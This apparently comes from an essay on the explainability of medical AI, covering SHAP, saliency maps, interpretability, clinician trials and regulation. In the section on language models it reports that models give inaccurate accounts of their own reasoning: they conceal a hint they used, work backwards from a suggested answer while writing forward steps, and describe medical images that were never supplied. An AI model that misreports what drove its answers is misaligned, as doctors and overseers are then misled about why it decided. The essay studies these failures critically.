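A reviewer can ask how much each input contributed instead of reading the whole calculation. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a distinction from a paper led by Boris Babic. Interpretable AI makes its decisions with a readable function, while explainable AI makes them with an opaque function and uses a second, readable function to approximate the opaque function's outputs.

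LIME and SHAP are two common methods of the second kind. LIME makes small changes to a patient's data, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's output and the average output and divides it among the inputs.

For the logistic unit described earlier, the SHAP calculation is short if we treat the findings as unrelated. When a patient has a finding, its score is its weight multiplied by the proportion of comparison patients without it. The table uses the trained weights and compares the 72-year-old woman, who had all three findings, with invented groups of patients on an ordinary ward and in intensive care. The scores apply to the sum that the unit converts into a probability.

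| Finding | Weight | Patients with it on the ward | Score | Patients with it in intensive care | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | 0.81 | 60% | 0.32 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Raised urea | 0.51 | 50% | 0.26 | 50% | 0.26 |
| Fast breathing | 1.11 | 20% | 0.89 | 80% | 0.22 |

Fast breathing is the most important finding in the first comparison and the least important in the second, although the woman and the model are the same. Both sets of scores are correct, but one explains why her estimate is higher than a typical ward patient's, and the other explains why it is higher than a typical intensive-care patient's. A doctor who doesn't know which comparison the software made could easily misread the scores.

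When a model responds to a combination of findings, a finding's SHAP score can also differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to a patient's estimated risk only if she has kidney disease and takes a certain drug. Compared with a patient who has neither, SHAP gives each factor a score of 0.2, but removing the drug from her record would lower the estimate by 0.4. Even that drop doesn't show that stopping the drug would make her safer, because the model may have learned only that the combination is associated with bad outcomes.

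For images, the scores usually form a heat map that highlights the most influential areas. These maps can be misleading. According to Fraser, the network that used knee X-rays to predict who avoids refried beans had spurious maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced similar maps. A map that hardly changes when the training is erased is weak evidence of what the network learned.

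Durán and Jongsma object more broadly that the program that produces the explanation is itself an algorithm, and it may ignore an important variable or create a misleading pattern. If we need a reason to trust the first algorithm, we also need one to trust the second, and adding a third to explain the second would only postpone the problem.

This argument is right about what an explanation can prove by itself, but we can test an explainer without explaining how it works. If a heat map indicates that a network relies on a shadow in the left lung, a researcher can erase the shadow and see whether the diagnosis changes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That seems plausible for everyday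 use. It is less reassuring when investigating harm to a patient, because the approximation may fail in that patient's case.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer, and the result often looks like the notes of a careful doctor. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning is faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method was roughly as follows:

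1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A.
3. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, they took this as evidence that it had used the hint.
4. They then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness. In a hospital, the hint might be a family doctor's guess at the diagnosis in a referral letter. The model could adopt that guess and then justify it at length from the blood results, without mentioning the letter.

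In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Sometimes a model consistently gave the same answer to both and produced a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

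The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases in which something had swayed the model, and measured how often it mentioned this. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often one kind of contradiction occurred across ordinary questions. A model that rarely contradicts itself could still be unreliable in reporting what influenced it.

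METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more encouraging result in August 2025. When hints were so complicated that a model had to do some calculation to benefit from them, its written reasoning almost always revealed that it was using the hint. If this holds in medicine, written reasoning is more useful for checking a long drug-dose calculation than for discovering whether a patient's address swayed the model. The models in all three studies have since had several successors, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

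Fraser's 2026 article reports a more basic failure. Researchers asked leading models that accept both text and pictures about medical images that nobody had supplied. The models described them anyway, with fabrication rates ranging from 0% to 100%. They invented less when the researchers explicitly told them to guess. A description of a missing X-ray can't be a faithful account of how the model reached its diagnosis. A doctor who read only the model's report might never realise that the upload had failed, although the input log would show it immediately.

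People also give plausible but mistaken reasons for their choices, as the shoppers did with the identical stockings. A doctor who asks a language model for its reasons should likewise treat the answer as a suggestion about what to check.

### Looking inside the model

Studying a model's internal activity can show whether its stated reasons are true. This is how Lindsey and colleagues discovered that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add numbers the way it said it did. In another experiment, they gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4.

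The cosine is really about 0.76, and the model had no way of calculating it. When the researchers traced the internal activity, they found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4, using the coming multiplication by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed. The written steps reversed the order of the actual reasoning. A reviewer reading them would have no reason to suspect this unless she checked the cosine.

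A medical version would be a model that reads a consultant's suspected diagnosis and then interprets an unclear scan to match. Studying the model's internals could in principle distinguish this from an independent reading of the scan, which would matter to a doctor who wanted a second opinion. But the method often fails to give a clear answer, takes expert work, and requires access to the model's weights, which companies usually keep private. It is promising for developers and regulators, but hospitals could not yet use it every time a family complains.

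### When results are enough

A hospital could ignore the model's reasoning and check only whether its decisions are right. Moor thought this was sometimes reasonable. He distinguished decisions under clear standards, which we can classify as correct or incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy standards, which are hard to classify this way.

Betting on horses has clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't. We can judge a bettor by how often he picks winners, and it hardly matters whether he can explain his picks. Grading essays has fuzzy standards. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so we judge her by the reasons she gives for them. Moor put MYCIN's advice in this category, since even experts disagreed about some treatments.

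He also allowed for cases in between, where the standards are clear but justifications still matter because there is no record of past decisions or nobody trusts the record. He thought studying a program's internal operation was useful, particularly for finding hidden bugs, but not essential in principle, since we judge most people competent from what they do, without examining their brains.

Under Moor's rule, a prediction that a patient will die within a month needs little justification, because it can be checked a month later. A recommendation to admit her needs more, because if she is admitted and survives, nobody knows whether she would also have survived at home. The asthma rule also shows how a model can have an excellent record on past patients but become dangerous when its predictions change how doctors treat new ones.

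Testing also gives imprecise error rates for small groups. If 2% of pneumonia patients have severe kidney disease and the hospital tests its model on 1,000 pneumonia patients, only about 20 will have the disease. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those 20, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

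Durán and Jongsma defend a more demanding version of testing, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. They look for evidence of reliability in comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, in checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, in the history of similar systems, and in the judgement of experts. They also note that reliability can differ between hospitals, giving the example of IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, in New York and Copenhagen.

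They say their approach doesn't require transparency, but they also list it as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary. The rest of their argument seems to support the first position better. A readable rule helps reviewers find errors, but a hospital can have good evidence that a system works even when no such rule is available.

### A double standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A doctor, for example, may be unable to fully explain how she decided. When we ask a person to justify a decision, we expect her to mention her goals and beliefs, not the activity of her nerve cells. Dennett's intentional stance provides this kind of explanation. Zerilli and colleagues think we should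 want the same kind from machines, and that a description of a system's inner architecture is usually less useful.

Medicine provides many examples that support tolerating some ignorance about why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked just as well. Insisting on an explanation can therefore be dangerous if it leads doctors to choose a system with a plausible explanation over a more accurate one.

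*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". One of its arguments is that clinicians may prefer these systems even when a black box is more accurate, and that designers should take this into account. A model that is right 90% of the time might save more lives than one that is right 95% of the time if doctors use the first and ignore the second. But this argument depends on doctors' current preferences, and it would be much weaker if training taught them to trust well-tested black boxes.

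There are better reasons to ask more of machines in some situations. Explanations in terms of goals and beliefs work badly when a device malfunctions because of a technical detail. Nobody could have repaired the heating in McCarthy's house by working out what goal to attribute to the thermostat, because the fault was a stuck valve. If software mixes up two units for urea, saying that it believed the patient's kidneys were failing is true in a way but doesn't identify what the hospital needs to fix.

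A model with an odd habit may repeat it in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, while a doctor with the same habit affects only her own patients. A model is also much easier to examine. A hospital can run it on a million invented patients overnight, or rerun a case with only the patient's age changed. It couldn't test a doctor this way and would have no right to try. It is reasonable to expect more evidence about the model because that evidence is easier to get.

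Zerilli and colleagues are probably right that a doctor rarely needs an account of the machine's internals. Their argument is less persuasive for the engineers and regulators who have to find out why a system failed. Taking the intentional stance also doesn't ensure that an explanation matches how the machine reached its decision. "The model recommended admission because it judged her to be at high risk" gives a doctor the right level of detail, but somebody still has to check that it's true.

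### What the patient needs to know

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) think that much of the debate about transparency concerns the wrong information. They imagine a patient called Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is better for her. But an opaque algorithm recommends palliative care, and studies show that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement. The algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which give less weight to time in poor health, and Bob follows its recommendation.

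Some invented numbers show what could go wrong. Suppose Alice would live 7 months with chemotherapy at a quality of 0.4, or 4 months with palliative care at a quality of 0.8. Then the algorithm would compare:

- Chemotherapy: 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 quality-adjusted months
- Palliative care: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 quality-adjusted months

Palliative care gets the higher score, but Alice would miss the birth. Alternatively, the algorithm might predict that she would die within five months even with chemotherapy, which would then only make her last months worse. It recommends palliative care in both cases, and Bob doesn't know which case he is in. He may override what Alice cares about most if he defers to the algorithm, and may lose valuable information about her chances if he ignores it.

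Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a decision should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to understand why it does. They imagine a doctor who says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and who does choose the best option for her. They still object, because the doctor has made a decision that belongs to the patient.

The human doctor in this example also fails their standard, so it is not really a double standard. A trace listing every multiplication wouldn't help Alice, but two numbers (how long she would probably live with each treatment) would help her a great deal. An opaque model could supply those numbers if its developers designed it to predict the results of each option instead of choosing one. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical system that goes further and sets out the value judgements explicitly. They doubt it would be enough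 to ask patients for their preferences in advance and feed the answers into the algorithm, because it would be hard to include every event like a granddaughter's birth.

Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They hold that a reliable system justifies a doctor in believing a result but not in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Two doctors both believe the algorithm and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear, because being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it.

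Moor's distinction helps here again. Testing can show whether a model is good at predicting how long Alice would live on each treatment, because that question has a fairly clear standard. No such standard exists for whether the extra months are worth the suffering, so a model's past accuracy can't settle that for her.

### Checking the rule before anyone uses it

A hospital can review a rule before it leads to a bad outcome. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, propose checking automatically whether a rule uses suitable kinds of evidence. The check applies to any rule written in their specialised programming language, whether by a person or an AI system.

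Bouzinier and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a program that searches a person's genetic variants for ones that might cause disease. Its rule selects 55 of about 5.6 million variants in a standard dataset. The rule is a sequence of tests, and the first test that a variant meets determines the result. They show the trace for one variant in a simplified version with 14 steps. The early steps would have rejected the variant if the data had been poor or if it had appeared in at least 1% of the copies of the gene in a population database (each person has two copies). The variant met none of the first 13 tests. The 14th selected it because it was inherited as one of a pair of different variants affecting the same gene.

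This is a faithful and readable trace, much like MYCIN's. It adds labels to each step showing the kind of evidence used, such as population genetics or clinical evidence, and whether that evidence concerns a single variant or a whole gene. Whoever writes a rule can state which kinds it allows. If someone then changed a step to use evidence about a whole gene but labelled it as evidence about the variant, the check would fail before the program processed any patient's data.

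The check has a narrow purpose, so a rule that uses the right kind of evidence but has a badly chosen cut-off would presumably pass. The method also doesn't apply directly to a network's weights. Bouzinier and colleagues discuss using it on rules that researchers extract from black-box models, but such a rule may fit the model's behaviour without describing how the model works, so approving the rule would not be the same as approving the model. They describe the software as a proof of concept and haven't tested it in live clinical care.

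### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

People who want machine decisions to come with explanations often assume that a doctor who sees a bad explanation will reject a bad recommendation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible, sometimes with help from an AI model.

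The researchers made some of the models systematically biased. One, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models could highlight parts of the chest X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Not applicable |
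| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The biased models made clinicians considerably worse, and the heat maps hardly helped. They made a difference of about 2 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training clinicians better might have improved the result. The experiment also tested only heat maps, and a sentence such as "this patient's age accounts for most of the estimate" might have been a clearer warning.

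The type of explanation did matter in *Care to Explain?* (2024), by Drew Prinster and colleagues. They showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that they said came from an AI system. Some of the advice highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, and some compared it with a similar image from an earlier patient. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the highlighted area were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 24% and 26% respectively, so highlighting helped physicians accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

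Written advice from language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with about 85% for the others.

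Other research suggests that these results are part of a wider problem with combining people and machines. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). As Fraser reports, the combinations did slightly worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. Explanations made no reliable difference. The combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because such people knew better when to ignore it.

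People usually did better with AI than without it, a more hopeful finding that the average doesn't show. A hospital that can't legally or practically let a model decide alone may still benefit from giving it to doctors, even if they sometimes overrule it wrongly.

How doctors and a model work together may also matter more than the model's explanation. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through cases with a language model that compared its assessment with theirs and pointed out where the two differed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary reference sources. Doctors can use a list of disagreements to see what to recheck, even though it doesn't show how the model reached its opinion.

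These experiments all used written cases or stored images, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. The results give good reason to doubt that adding an explanation is enough to make a system safe. Review may still help the people who build and test these systems, because they have more time and can compare many cases.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images or certain other signals.

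The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, is not legally binding but explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show which patient information it used and whether anything important was missing. The agency considers software for urgent decisions unlikely to meet the conditions, because the professional wouldn't have time to review the recommendation properly. The revision added that the FDA would generally not enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

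A CURB-65 calculator would pass the review test easily, but it is much less clear how a large neural network could. A doctor who is told that the developers trained it on 40,000 patients learns how they made it, but not why this woman's estimate is 0.30. Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective. Patients' safety then depends more on testing than on the doctor's review. Clinicians did poorly at spotting the biased models, so this may well protect patients better.

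The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to come with information that helps users interpret their output. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, and override or stop it. High-risk systems include software that prioritises patients in an emergency and much of the AI in medical devices.

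These duties have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists individually, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. But this right covers only the individually listed uses. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue could ask for an explanation, but the right generally wouldn't extend to someone whose radiologist missed a cancer after using an AI-based device, because that device is high-risk by the other route.

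European data protection law gives people a separate right to information about fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.
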